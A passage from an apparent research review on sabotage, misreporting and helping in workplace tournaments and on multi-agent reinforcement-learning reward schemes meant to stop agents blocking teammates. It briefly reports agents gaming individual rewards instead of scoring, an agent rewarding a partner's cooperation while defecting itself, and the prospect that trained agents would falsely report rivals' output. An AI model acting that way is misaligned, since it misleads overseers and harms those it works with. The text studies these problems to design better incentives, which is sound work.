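In the 2011 journal version of *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch attribute the lower sabotage in the second version to calling the act "sabotage". But the other employment terms changed at the same time, so that word may not explain the whole drop. In tournaments, where sabotage was profitable, it fell by only a tenth with the new wording, which chance could explain.

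Chat reduced sabotage more, partly because groups used it to agree on high, equal wages in return for effort. The effects of chat on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, which is consistent with the earlier argument about retaliation.

Employers seem to have anticipated sabotage. They chose tournaments in 59% of rounds with the neutral wording, but in about 85% when Harbring and Irlenbusch removed the option to sabotage.

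### Misreporting a colleague's work

Sabotage in that experiment meant typing a number into a computer. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) used real work and a subtler kind of harm, misreporting other people's work. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them. They then counted the envelopes in each other's boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box between 0 and 1. A supervisor did the same. Finally, a postal worker with no stake in the result checked all the envelopes to show who had misreported.

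Under the piece rate, students earned $1 per envelope, multiplied by the quality rating. In the tournament, the best worker also won $25. Pay depended on the supervisor's figures in one version of the tournament, and on both those figures and colleagues' reports in the other.

| Average per worker | Piece rate | Tournament, supervisor's figures | Tournament, colleagues' reports count |
|---|---|---|---|
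| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by colleagues | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The prize raised quality-adjusted output by about 11% when only the supervisor's figures counted, but output was about 13% lower than under the piece rate when colleagues' reports counted. In the 2010 journal version, Carpenter and colleagues conclude that tournaments raise effort only without such "office politics". The extra output was expensive even without office politics. A group of eight produced about 9.4 more quality-adjusted envelopes for $25 in prize money and $9.40 in ordinary pay, or about $3.70 per extra envelope.

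Misreporting takes credit from a colleague but leaves the work intact, so it doesn't count as blocking unless it also lowers output. Here it seems to have lowered output by discouraging people. Only 60% of workers in the tournament with colleagues' reports expected accurate counts, compared with almost 90% of all participants. Once Carpenter and colleagues controlled for this expectation, output was no longer lower than under the piece rate. But they asked about it at the end of the session, and some workers may have expected poor reports because they had been careless.

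In the fourth version of the experiment, colleagues' reports affected piece-rate pay, so a worker could lower a colleague's pay but gain nothing by it. The results did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary piece rate, and Carpenter and colleagues combined the two in their analysis. On average, workers on piece rates gave each other slightly too much credit. Workers could lower a colleague's pay in both this version and the tournament with colleagues' reports, but they misreported heavily only in the tournament, where doing so could win them a prize.

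However, students also seem to have reacted to the competition itself. When the supervisor judged the tournament, colleagues' reports did not affect pay, but they were still almost one envelope too low, though the difference is only weakly significant. Similarly, some language-model agents may have cared about their place on a list of revenues, even though it carried no reward.

Students credited each other with 79% of the quality-adjusted output that the postal worker found, and only nine of about 280 reports gave a colleague a count of zero. False reports carried no penalty, so a student who cared only about winning would have reported zero for every rival.

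### The ablest as targets

Carpenter and colleagues found that when co-workers' reports decided the prize, workers systematically undercounted only the output of people who had completed more envelopes than they had. They typically reported a lead of four envelopes as a lead of three.

Chowdhury and Gürtler also find, across the literature, that most sabotage is aimed at the ablest contestant. In a team, this choice of target reduces total output most. If a saboteur can halve one colleague's output, the team loses six items when the target normally delivers twelve, but only three when the target delivers six. Contestants of equal ability can also single someone out, because whoever happens to do well in the early rounds can become the main threat. A prize could therefore lead a team of identical robots to sabotage whichever one was lucky at the start.

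### Helping and holding back in real workplaces

Withheld help is harder to detect than a false count. *Incentives for Helping on the Job* (Drago and Garvey, 1998) reports a survey that asked workers in Australian manufacturing how inclined others in their work group were to help. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, people seemed to help less where promotion incentives were strong. They caution that workers had no financial reason to answer such sensitive questions accurately, and that company culture or feelings about particular colleagues may have influenced the answers. Firms with strong promotion incentives may also differ from others in ways that discourage helping.

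Sport provides better records, but mostly of sabotage between opponents. Both laboratory papers describe a study by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2006), which compared football before and after a rule change that raised the reward for winning. As a control, the study used another competition between the same teams in which the rewards had not changed. After the change, teams attacked more and also played dirtier. The number of goals stayed about the same, apparently because the extra attacking and fouling cancelled out, much as effort and sabotage nearly did in the laboratory.

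Relative pay can also lower output without any sabotage. In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) compared fruit pickers' productivity under a piece rate and under pay based on how much each picked relative to co-workers. The average picker was at least 50% more productive under the piece rate. Under relative pay, pickers held back because picking more would lower their colleagues' earnings.

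In a simplified example of what they stood to gain, two pickers share $20 an hour in proportion to how much they pick. If each picks 10 kilos, each earns $10. If both slow down to 6 kilos, they still earn $10 each and are less tired. If one then speeds up to 10 kilos alone, that picker earns $12.50, but the other's pay falls to $7.50. The pickers' restraint was the opposite of blocking, since each gave up credit and left more for the others. It helped the pickers but hurt the farm, because less was picked.

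Bandiera and colleagues found that pickers held back more when they worked beside friends, but only when they could see one another's work. They may have feared how colleagues would react if they worked too hard. Kindness alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because a picker who wanted to spare colleagues would have held back even when unseen.

### Choosing a pay scheme

People who expect sabotage may try to avoid the contest. Dugar and Kamei tested this in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (2025) with 630 experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. They mistakenly cite Bandiera and colleagues' study of fruit pickers as evidence that workers obstruct one another, but their own experiment measured misreporting directly.

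The packers worked in groups of three, without seeing each other work, and had three minutes to pack tomatoes into a basket. A packer's score was the number of tomatoes multiplied by a quality rating, and the packer with the highest score won. Three pay schemes divided the same 1,400 rupees in different ways:

- small gap: 600 for the winner and 400 for each of the others;
- medium gap: 800 and 300;
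- large gap: 1,000 and 200.

Each packer tried two of the schemes and then chose one for a final round. In some sessions, an expert scored the baskets. In others, the two colleagues in the group scored them, while the expert secretly scored the same baskets for comparison.

Colleagues were much harsher when more money was at stake. Among packers who tried both the small and the large gap, colleagues' scores were 8% below the expert's with the small gap and 32% below with the large one. Most of the difference came from quality ratings, which are easier to lower without obviously lying. Some of it may have been honest disagreement, because the packers worked faster and less neatly for the larger prize. But colleagues also undercounted by 4.4 tomatoes with the large gap, compared with 1.1 with the small one, and a count leaves little room for opinion. In roughly 30 to 40% of groups, the colleagues'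 ranking differed from the expert's.

The packers' choices depended heavily on who judged them.

| Schemes on offer | Chose the smaller gap, expert judging | Chose the smaller gap, colleagues judging |
|---|---|---|
| Small or medium gap | 1% | 43% |
| Medium or large gap | 0% | 77% |
| Small or large gap | 0% | 91% |

Money alone does not explain this. Sabotage can change who wins, but the group still receives 1,400 rupees in total, so a packer with an average chance of winning can expect about 467 rupees under any of the schemes. Dugar and Kamei argue that packers also disliked being treated unfairly and perhaps disliked treating others unfairly.

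They then made the unequal scheme much more generous, paying the winner 1,250 rupees and the others 250, while the more equal scheme paid 450 and 300. The group's total was 67% higher under the unequal scheme, but 60% of packers chose the more equal one. Someone who cared only about money, and had an average chance of winning under the more equal scheme, would choose it only if their chance of winning the 1,250-rupee prize was below 10%.

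Local differences could explain part of the contrast between the two kinds of judges, because Dugar and Kamei used packers from different villages. They held the original sessions with colleagues as judges in December 2023 and those with the expert in June and November 2024. The generous version allows a better comparison, because they ran it in June 2024 with packers from the same village as one of the expert-judged groups. All 90 packers in that expert-judged group chose the large gap over the small one. Only 40% of those judged by colleagues in the generous version chose the unequal scheme, although it offered them a much better deal.

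The evidence on output is less consistent. Moving from the small gap to the large one raised the packers' true scores by 19% when the expert judged, but by only about 3% when colleagues judged, an increase that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that sabotage weakens the incentive to work. But moving from the small gap to the medium one had no effect when the expert judged and raised scores by 9% when colleagues did.

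### From people to artificial agents

Artificial agents rewarded in the same way face the same incentive, because it comes from the pay rule. But people's responses to it also depended on feelings and relationships that an artificial agent may lack.

Guilt is one likely reason so few students reported zero for their rivals. Nothing similar restrains a reinforcement-learning agent unless the designer adds a penalty for false reports. If false reports carried no penalty and raised the agent's chance of winning, enough training would push it towards reporting zero for every rival. The envelope experiment may therefore greatly understate how much these agents would misreport.

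The case is less clear for language models, because they have learned from human writing about fairness and cheating. Calling an action "sabotage" might discourage them, as it did some students, but that wording had little effect on students when sabotage could win them a prize.

Friendship, fear of a colleague's reaction, and the prospect of meeting the same rival again can also restrain people from sabotage. *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (Vandegrift and Yavas, 2010) found that people chose sabotage less often when they faced the same rival repeatedly than when they met new ones. But the overall effect was mixed, and less able participants performed worse against a constant rival. Agents with no memory of one another lack this restraint. An employee who sabotages colleagues also risks dismissal and a bad reference, while an agent that its operator resets after every run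 carries no record into the next one.

Other human reactions may have made the harm in these experiments greater than it would be among robots. The students who expected unfair reports seem to have worked less, and workers on equal pay sabotaged one another for no gain. A robot trained only on its own reward has no resentment, and if that reward doesn't penalize effort, it has no reason to slow down because a rival might cheat. The fruit pickers' restraint also depended on effort being a burden, so robots that aren't penalized for using energy or time would gain nothing from such a truce.

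## Tests of shared and exchanged rewards

Friendship and guilt restrain people, and a designer can give robots a substitute by adding part of each teammate's reward to a robot's own. Researchers have tried methods ranging from a fixed bonus for a teammate's success to rewards that agents learn to give one another.

### A bonus for a teammate's delivery

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a fixed bonus in a simulated warehouse where two robots carry requested shelves to a goal and then return them. The robot that completes either step earns 0.5 points, and the other earns 0.125. Lee and colleagues wanted each robot to carry shelves itself without hindering the other, and to learn more easily which of its actions had earned a reward.

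A robot's own work therefore counts four times as much as its teammate's. This happens to be the break-even ratio for the two delivery agents in the theoretical example, where the blocker gains one item and the victim loses four. Under the warehouse rule, the blocker would earn 0.5 points for its own item and lose 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 points of bonus. If the victim lost only three items, the blocker would still come out 0.125 points ahead, although the pair would deliver two fewer items. The rule would have to give both robots the same reward to discourage all blocking that lowers the total.

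The robots also still have a reason to race for a shelf, because the one that delivers it earns 0.5 points instead of 0.125. Racing does no harm if the pair delivers the same number of shelves whoever wins.

Lee and colleagues did not test whether the reward rule prevents hindering. They were studying communication between robots, so they gave every team the same rule, and they counted delivered shelves rather than obstructions. Their warehouse also removes one way to obstruct a teammate, because robots can put shelves down only in storage spaces, not in corridors.

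### Finding the smallest exchange that works

A designer who guesses the ratio may share too little reward to stop selfish behaviour, or more than necessary. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, developed a way to estimate how much reward agents need to exchange in a game too complex to solve on paper. Their method uses the reward exchange from the theoretical example, in which each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others.

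The self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still doing better by cooperating, whatever the others do. A level of 1 means that the agents hardly need to exchange anything. With n agents, the lowest possible level is 1/n, where all agents receive the same reward.

Suppose four players each have a dollar and can put any part of it into a fund that pays all four equally. The fund triples the first 50 cents from each player and doubles the rest. If players keep a share s of their own reward and exchange the remainder, each extra cent a player contributes changes that player's reward by 3/4 − s cents for the first 50 cents and by 2/4 − s cents after that. Players who keep between half and three-quarters of their own reward therefore contribute 50 cents, and those who keep less than half contribute the whole dollar. The self-interest level is about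 0.5, but a smaller exchange still produces some cooperation.

Willis and colleagues applied the idea to three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test games for groups of agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back faster when more remain in the patch and not at all once it is empty. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among mushrooms that reward the eater, the whole group or everyone except the eater.

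The estimate takes three steps:

1. One agent learns the game alone, and the experimenters then add the others gradually. Every agent keeps all of its own reward, so the group has every chance to become selfish.
2. Training continues while s falls in stages. At first an agent's own reward counts 20 times as much as each teammate's, and by the end it counts the same. Each stage lasts 9,000 episodes.
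3. The experimenters repeat the training five times, find the stage with the highest average total, and then look for the largest s whose total is not significantly lower.

Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder to pass. If even these agents learn to cooperate at some value of s, agents that start out less selfish probably will too.

In Commons Harvest, without exchanging rewards, groups of two to four agents preserved the apple patches, but groups of five to seven stripped them. An agent gets the whole benefit of an apple it picks, but everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent bears less of that loss in a larger group. The table gives the total reward of the seven-agent group around the point where it recovered.

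| Own reward compared with each teammate's | Share kept, s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 2.5 to 1 | 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 1.67 to 1 | 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Agents therefore had to give away about 70% of their reward in the first game and slightly more in the second. The difference between the games is uncertain because it depends on the significance level. Willis and colleagues used 10%, and at that level the total reward in Clean Up was significantly lower at 0.29 than at its best. This shortfall was not significant at the more common 5% level, which would have given both games the same range.

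We can compare the earlier exchange threshold with the warehouse rule by writing it as the weight of an agent's own reward relative to each teammate's. The threshold then equals the teammates' combined loss from a selfish act divided by the agent's gain. The estimate for Commons Harvest is what we would expect if that loss were 2.5 to 3 times the gain. The warehouse ratio of 4 to 1 is above this range, so it would have left these agents selfish.

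However, part of the exchange may have been needed only to undo selfish behavior the agents had already learned. In another test, Willis and colleagues started with agents that had learned the game alone and had never played in a selfish group. These agents learned to cooperate even at an s slightly above the estimated range, although more slowly. A designer who shares rewards from the beginning may therefore need a smaller exchange than one who retrains agents that are already selfish.

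Neither game tests blocking directly. An agent that avoids cleaning the river is free-riding. Picking the last apple in a patch comes closer to blocking, because it takes an apple that others could have had and lowers their later output. However, Willis and colleagues did not check whether agents chose patches that their teammates needed.

Agents also do not learn to coordinate by exchanging rewards. Even after they recovered, the seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less than one agent did alone. By the last stage they had a team reward, so all would have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested.

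In Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards slightly lowered the total reward, and the group did best when one agent behaved selfishly. Even a selfish agent has reason to eat the mushrooms that reward the whole group, because eating one makes more of the same kind grow, and the agent benefits when others eat those. Agents that began training in a full group did not learn this because the benefit came much later. Poor results under individual rewards can therefore look like a conflict of interest when the agents have only failed to learn what is good for them.

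### Why sharing everything can lower the total

In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the new groups that Willis and colleagues trained did best at the estimated self-interest level and worse with a full team reward. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* had already reported a similar pattern in Clean Up, where partly selfish agents earned over 30% more than agents that shared all their rewards. The experiment used three pairs of agents, and each agent's reward was a weighted average of its own reward, its pair's average and the average of all six. The experimenters trained eight groups with each set of weights.

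Both averages include the agent's own reward, so the table converts the weights into the amount that agent receives from each point any agent earns.

| Weights on self, pair and everyone | From its own point | From its partner's point | From an outsider's point | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |
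| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |

In the best of these groups, an agent's own apples counted 2.5 times as much as any other agent's. That ratio is at the edge of the range Willis and colleagues later estimated for Clean Up, even though the two experiments used different versions of the game and different numbers of agents.

The groups differed mainly in how they divided the work. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and two picked more than 700 apples each. In a typical run with the second set of weights, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. Two cleaners were enough to keep the apples growing, so the other two under full sharing were largely unnecessary.

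The cleaners had little incentive to find this out. A cleaner with a full team reward already received a sixth of every apple, and picking one itself would have earned it only another sixth of a point. With slight self-interest, the same apple was worth a third of a point. The agents' interests did not conflict, since all six would have earned more under full sharing if two cleaners had switched to picking. They stayed in a poor division of labour because the reward signal for switching was too weak.

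*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* explains theoretically why this signal weakens as a team grows. Each agent's equal share gets closer to the average reward of the whole group, until the agent receives almost the same reward whatever it does.

Sharing with a few teammates can still help a lot. In a small environment built on the earlier example of a visit that unlocks a reward elsewhere, a single agent achieved 25% of the best possible result and a pair achieved 67%, but larger teams gained less and less from each extra member. In Clean Up, teams of two and four did best. A team of six had three cleaners, two of which tended to clean the same stretch of river. Each of these teams made up the whole population, so adding teammates crowded the environment as well as diluting the reward. The experiment with three pairs avoids this problem because it always had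 six agents.

Learners can also cooperate more than their rewards seem to justify. In another test of the credo weights, 25 agents in five teams played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen partners and shared rewards only within their own team. The calculated incentives favoured defection, yet almost all of them learned to cooperate with outsiders as well as teammates. The experimenters suggest that sharing made rewards less erratic and that cooperation with teammates gave the agents a strong positive signal.

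### Learning separately from each reward

Choosing a compromise between individual and team rewards takes trial and error, and any single mixture may suit one stage of training better than another. In 2022, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping the two rewards apart. Their method, IRAT, gives each agent two policies, which learn at the same time:

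1. The individual policy controls the agent during training and learns from the individual reward, which is frequent and easy to learn from.
2. The team policy learns from the same experience but uses the team reward. It gives more weight to actions that it would have chosen more often than the individual policy did, and less weight to the others.
3. Early in training, a penalty keeps the team policy close to the individual policy, so that it picks up basic skills. This penalty weakens over time. A second penalty, which draws the individual policy towards the team policy, grows stronger.
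4. After training, only the team policy controls the agent.

The individual policy changes by the larger of two possible steps when its own reward pushes it towards the team policy, and by the smaller one when its reward pushes it away. A delivery robot trained this way might first learn to fetch parcels for its own points. If it also learned to obstruct its teammate, it should gradually learn from the team reward to stop, without forgetting how to fetch parcels.

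Wang and colleagues tested IRAT on tasks in which the individual reward was useful, misleading or in conflict with the team's goal. In the task with conflicting rewards, three agents had to reach a target at the same moment, but each also earned a point for avoiding collisions. The target was much smaller than the agents, so they could not reach it together without colliding. Agents with only the team reward never learned the task because they almost never succeeded by chance. Agents with only the individual reward approached the target but then learned to keep apart. Agents trained with IRAT earned a much higher team reward than those trained with any of the alternatives, and they collided more often as a result.

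In a five-a-side football game, IRAT reached an average of six goals per match within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Agents trained on the team reward alone eventually scored about as many goals. Agents trained on the individual reward alone improved quickly at first but scored less after about 15 million steps, when they found ways to collect individual rewards without scoring. Agents that trained on individual rewards first and switched to the team reward later did badly in several of the simpler tasks, apparently because they forgot their earlier skills before they could learn anything new from the rare team reward.

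None of these tasks clearly rewarded an agent for taking credit from a teammate. In the task with the small target, the individual reward even kept agents out of each other's way. IRAT may also be slow to discourage blocking, because the individual policy chooses the actions during training and the team policy initially has to stay close to it.

### Payments that agents learn to make

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an older method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), in which agents choose whom to reward. Each agent has an ordinary policy and an incentive function, which sets how much reward to give each of the other agents based on what they do. In the delivery example, B could reward A for staying out of its way, and any reward worth between one and four items would leave both better off than if A blocked B.

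Agents could in principle learn to make payments as they learn any other action, but a payment seldom brings an immediate benefit. B pays A today, and A may become less likely to block only after training on many such payments. LIO deals with the delay by tracing each payment through the recipient's learning:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another according to their current incentive functions.
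2. Each agent updates its policy, using both the rewards from the task and the payments it received.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own task reward in the second episode, minus the cost of the payments it made in the first.

In the fourth step, LIO calculates how a slightly different incentive would have changed the giver's own reward. It multiplies the incentive's effect on the recipient's new policy by the effect of that policy change on the giver's reward. If the giver has several teammates, it adds up the results for all of them.

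Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, an agent earns 10 points by going through a door, but only if the other gives up a point to pull a lever. Agents with ordinary individual rewards never cooperated, because neither had a reason to pull the lever. Agents with LIO came close to the best possible total of 9 points. Agents that treated payments as ordinary actions sometimes succeeded, but their results varied greatly between runs.

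In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Agents with individual rewards also learned to clean, even when they could reward each other through ordinary actions, but they then competed for the apples, which lowered their combined reward. Yang and colleagues do not say whether these agents got in each other's way or only spent too much time picking, so the result suggests competition for credit but does not measure blocking.

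Agents did not always reward each other for the right acts. Halfway through training in Clean Up, an agent gave larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it also rewarded misses, probably because its partner no longer missed often enough for it to keep learning the difference. A fixed reward for a specific act, like the 10% bonus for sharing information among language-model agents, avoids this drift but requires the designer to know in advance which acts are worth rewarding.

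An agent can also exploit a partner through the rewards it gives. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating while continuing to defect itself. Their combined reward was about −3, compared with −2 when two LIO agents cooperated. Yang and colleagues left how to prevent such misuse as an open problem. In a contest for first place, one agent could reward a second for obstructing a third.

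Willis and colleagues describe three later methods for transferring rewards. In the method by Yi and colleagues (2022), agents exchange rewards with others nearby. Christoffersen and colleagues (2022) use contracts that make payments depend on specific joint actions, and Schmid and colleagues (2023) use a market in which agents acquire shares in each other's rewards. Willis and colleagues prefer a single fixed share because payments for individual actions need a rule for every combination of actions in every state. With a fixed share, nobody has to observe the helpful act either, only the reward that follows from it.

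### One key for two doors

An agent cannot easily reward help that it never sees. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, describes a task in which two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both earn another point if they open both doors within 150 steps. The first agent to use the key therefore has to put it down for the other to pick up. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there.

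Once the first agent's door is open, keeping the key does not help it and prevents both agents from getting the collective bonus, which is twice as large as the reward for opening a door. Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine learning algorithms, including several designed for cooperative teams, and repeated the training ten times for each. Yet all nine ended up earning the bonus less often than agents that acted at random.

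With three of the algorithms, agents still learned to open their own doors. With most of the algorithms designed for teams, agents did worse and almost entirely stopped putting the key down. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not bring any of the algorithms tested above the random level.

The timing of the reward explains much of the difficulty. An agent that drops the key too early may lose its 0.5 points, and it can easily learn from that loss. An agent that drops the key at the right moment gains only if its partner finds it, reaches the other door and opens it. If an inexperienced partner manages this once in 20 attempts, dropping the key at the right moment is worth only 0.05 points on average, a tenth of what the agent risks by dropping it too soon. Agents can therefore easily learn never to drop the key, which leaves their partners unable to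 practise opening the other door.

Agents with a simple form of policy-gradient learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns, did much better once they could also see their own last action. They could then connect the bonus with dropping the key earlier. Their success still varied widely between runs, but a correction that Malenfant and Richards added to the learning rule made it more consistent. The algorithms designed for teams still failed with this information.

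An agent that keeps the key withholds help, but it isn't blocking for credit, because its own reward falls along with its partner's. An observer who saw only that one agent had the key and the other was waiting could easily mistake this for blocking. The same difficulty could affect agents that really are blocking. A robot that has learned to occupy a doorway may not discover that a team bonus makes leaving worthwhile, especially if the extra deliveries come much later and its teammate has had little practice making them. The designer may have to let the robot observe its own past actions, or train the teammate first, before a bonus has any effect.

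### A larger total, unequally divided

Reward sharing also assumes that someone can read every agent's reward, which is difficult when the agents belong to different companies. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent estimate the others' rewards instead. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies the same prediction to the others. For example, when an agent sees another pick an apple, it can estimate the reward from what apples have been worth to itself.

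The agent then applies a "social preference" to these estimates, a rule for how much the others' results matter to it. A benevolent agent gains when the others do well on average, much like a robot with the warehouse bonus. An agent with inequity aversion loses reward when it is ahead of the others or behind them. Mohamed and colleagues either added this social term to the agent's reward or used the estimates to set how strongly each experience changed its policy.

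In Escape Room, Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the best of the new agents achieved a higher total return and a higher Nash welfare (the product of the agents' returns) than learners with purely individual rewards. In Escape Room and Clean Up, they also did as well as agents that could see everyone's true rewards. The agents' estimates of one another's rewards work best when everyone values the same things. If one robot earns points for heavy parcels and another for urgent ones, each will misjudge how well the other is doing.

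Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive versions often left one agent with "almost nothing". In Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced the highest total, but almost all the extra output went to a single agent, so the group did no better on welfare. In the doorway example, the arrangement with the largest total also had the lowest Nash welfare.

In these games, some agent has to do the unrewarded work, and it may be the same one every time. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a "standing ledger", a running record of how much it thinks every agent has earned over many episodes. Further gains to an agent that has been ahead then count for less. With this record, the agents in Escape Room took turns at the unrewarded work instead of always leaving it to the same ones.

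Whether such inequality matters depends on who needs the reward. In one of the Clean Up groups that Willis and colleagues trained, an agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. The exchange counted a share of everyone else's apples toward its reward, but only as a training signal. If the agents were robots with one owner, the owner would care only about the total. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits to discourage overfishing. A country that held back its fleet would then need to receive real money.

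Making agents dislike inequality can give them a new motive to block. Suppose a slow agent delivers 10 items and its faster teammate delivers 14, and the slow agent loses α points for every item it is behind and β points for every item it is ahead. If it blocks its teammate, it gains the usual one item and the teammate loses the usual four, so they finish with 11 and 10. The slow agent's reward rises by 1 + 4α − β, so a larger penalty for being behind makes blocking more rewarding.

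Making agents dislike only being ahead is safer but does not solve the problem. When two equally fast agents deliver 10 items each, blocking puts the blocker five items ahead and changes its reward by 1 − 5β, so any β above 0.2 removes the motive to block. For the slow agent, the change is 1 − β, so β would have to be above 1. A plain bonus for a teammate's deliveries discourages blocking equally in both cases, because the blocker loses the same amount of bonus whether its victim was ahead or level.

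## Tests of rewards based on marginal contribution

A designer who makes agents share rewards has to decide how much they should share. A difference reward avoids that decision by paying each agent only for what the group gains from its presence:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

Here z is what all the agents do, G is the group's result, and z₋ᵢ is z with agent i removed or with i's action replaced by a fixed default.

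In the example with two equally fast delivery agents, A and B deliver 20 items in total when neither blocks. B would deliver 10 alone, so A's difference reward is 20 − 10 = 10. If A blocks B, the total falls to 17 and A's difference reward falls to 7, because B would still have delivered 10 without A. Blocking raises A's individual reward by one point but lowers its difference reward by three, the same amount by which the group's total falls. The loss is also three points if B is blocking too, because the total then falls from 17 to 14.

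This works only if the second term does not depend on what A does. Suppose the designer calculated that term by deleting A's deliveries from the record. B's recorded deliveries after A has blocked it are 6, so A would receive 17 − 6 = 11. This is the same as A's individual reward, so A would again gain by blocking B. The second term should be the number of deliveries B would have made without A, but the record shows only how many B made while A was obstructing it.

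### Two requirements for a good reward

Difference rewards grew out of research at NASA in the late 1990s. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked how to reward large numbers of learning agents so that they do not work at cross-purposes. They proposed two requirements for such rewards, factoredness and learnability.

A reward is factored if a change in one agent's behaviour raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the group's result. For any two situations z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

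Dᵢ(z) ≥ Dᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′).

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) point out in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* that making agents' rewards add up to the group's result is not enough. Under such rewards, any change that benefits every agent also benefits the group, but an agent can still gain at the others' expense. For example, the delivery agents' individual points add up to the total number of items, but an agent still benefits from blocking another.

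Learnability measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own actions relative to other agents' actions. A team reward is factored, but its learnability falls as the team grows. An individual reward is usually easy to learn from but may not be factored.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, note that a reward stays factored if the designer subtracts from the group's result any term that does not depend on the agent's own action. The designer can therefore choose a term that cancels as much of the teammates' influence as possible. In the earlier calculation, an agent receiving a team reward in a team of ten needed about 80 runs with blocking and 80 without to notice a loss of three items. If the subtraction cancelled all the variation in its teammates' output, 8 runs of each kind would be enough.

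### The bar problem

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested these ideas on a version of economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Every week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest with six visitors and close to zero when the bar is packed. All the agents have to go, and there are four times as many as the bar can comfortably hold in a week, so the best arrangement sends six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

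Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night, adjusted it after every visit, and chose nights with higher estimates more often. The experimenters compared three rewards:

- equal division, which splits each night's value among that night's visitors;
- a team reward, which gives every agent the total value of the week;
- a difference reward, which gives each agent the week's total minus what the total would have been without its visit.

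| Reward | Group's result in week 2,000 of a typical run | Time to reach the best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 3.25 | Did not reach it, and results got worse over time |
| Team reward | 6.01 | About 6,500 weeks |
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Less than 220 weeks |

Equal division fails for the same reason that agents block one another. Suppose the agents are in the best arrangement, and one of them moves from the packed night to a night with six visitors. Under equal division, its share rises from almost nothing to 0.31, but the six agents already there lose 0.34 between them, so the group is worse off by about 0.03. Every other agent on the packed night also gains by moving, until there are 24 agents on each night of the week. Under the difference reward, the move lowers the agent's own reward by about 0.03, so it stays.

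The team reward gave agents the right incentive, since it eventually led to the best arrangement too, but they learned slowly from it. Wolpert and colleagues estimate that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable. In an easier version where only one night counted, agents needed 1,250 weeks with the team reward, about five times as long as with the difference reward. Adding agents also worsened results with the team reward but had little effect on results with the difference reward.

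The difference reward was unusually easy to calculate here. An agent's visit affects the value of only one night, so the other six nights cancel out and the agent needs to know only how many others came on its own night. The experimenters had an exact formula for what that night would have been worth without the agent. A warehouse designer has no such formula and would have to estimate what B would have delivered alone.

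Later experiments gave the same ranking. In Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, 20 agents each placed one item in a bin, and the group tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, 72% of runs with the difference reward were within one bin of the best result, compared with none of the runs with the team reward.

### When one agent's choice determines another's

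In the bar problem, an agent's choice of night does not change where anyone else goes that week, but a blocker does change what its teammate can do. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer) describes an experiment that is closer to blocking. Each "leader" had two "followers" that had to attend on the night the leader chose, and the group's result depended on which nights all three attended.

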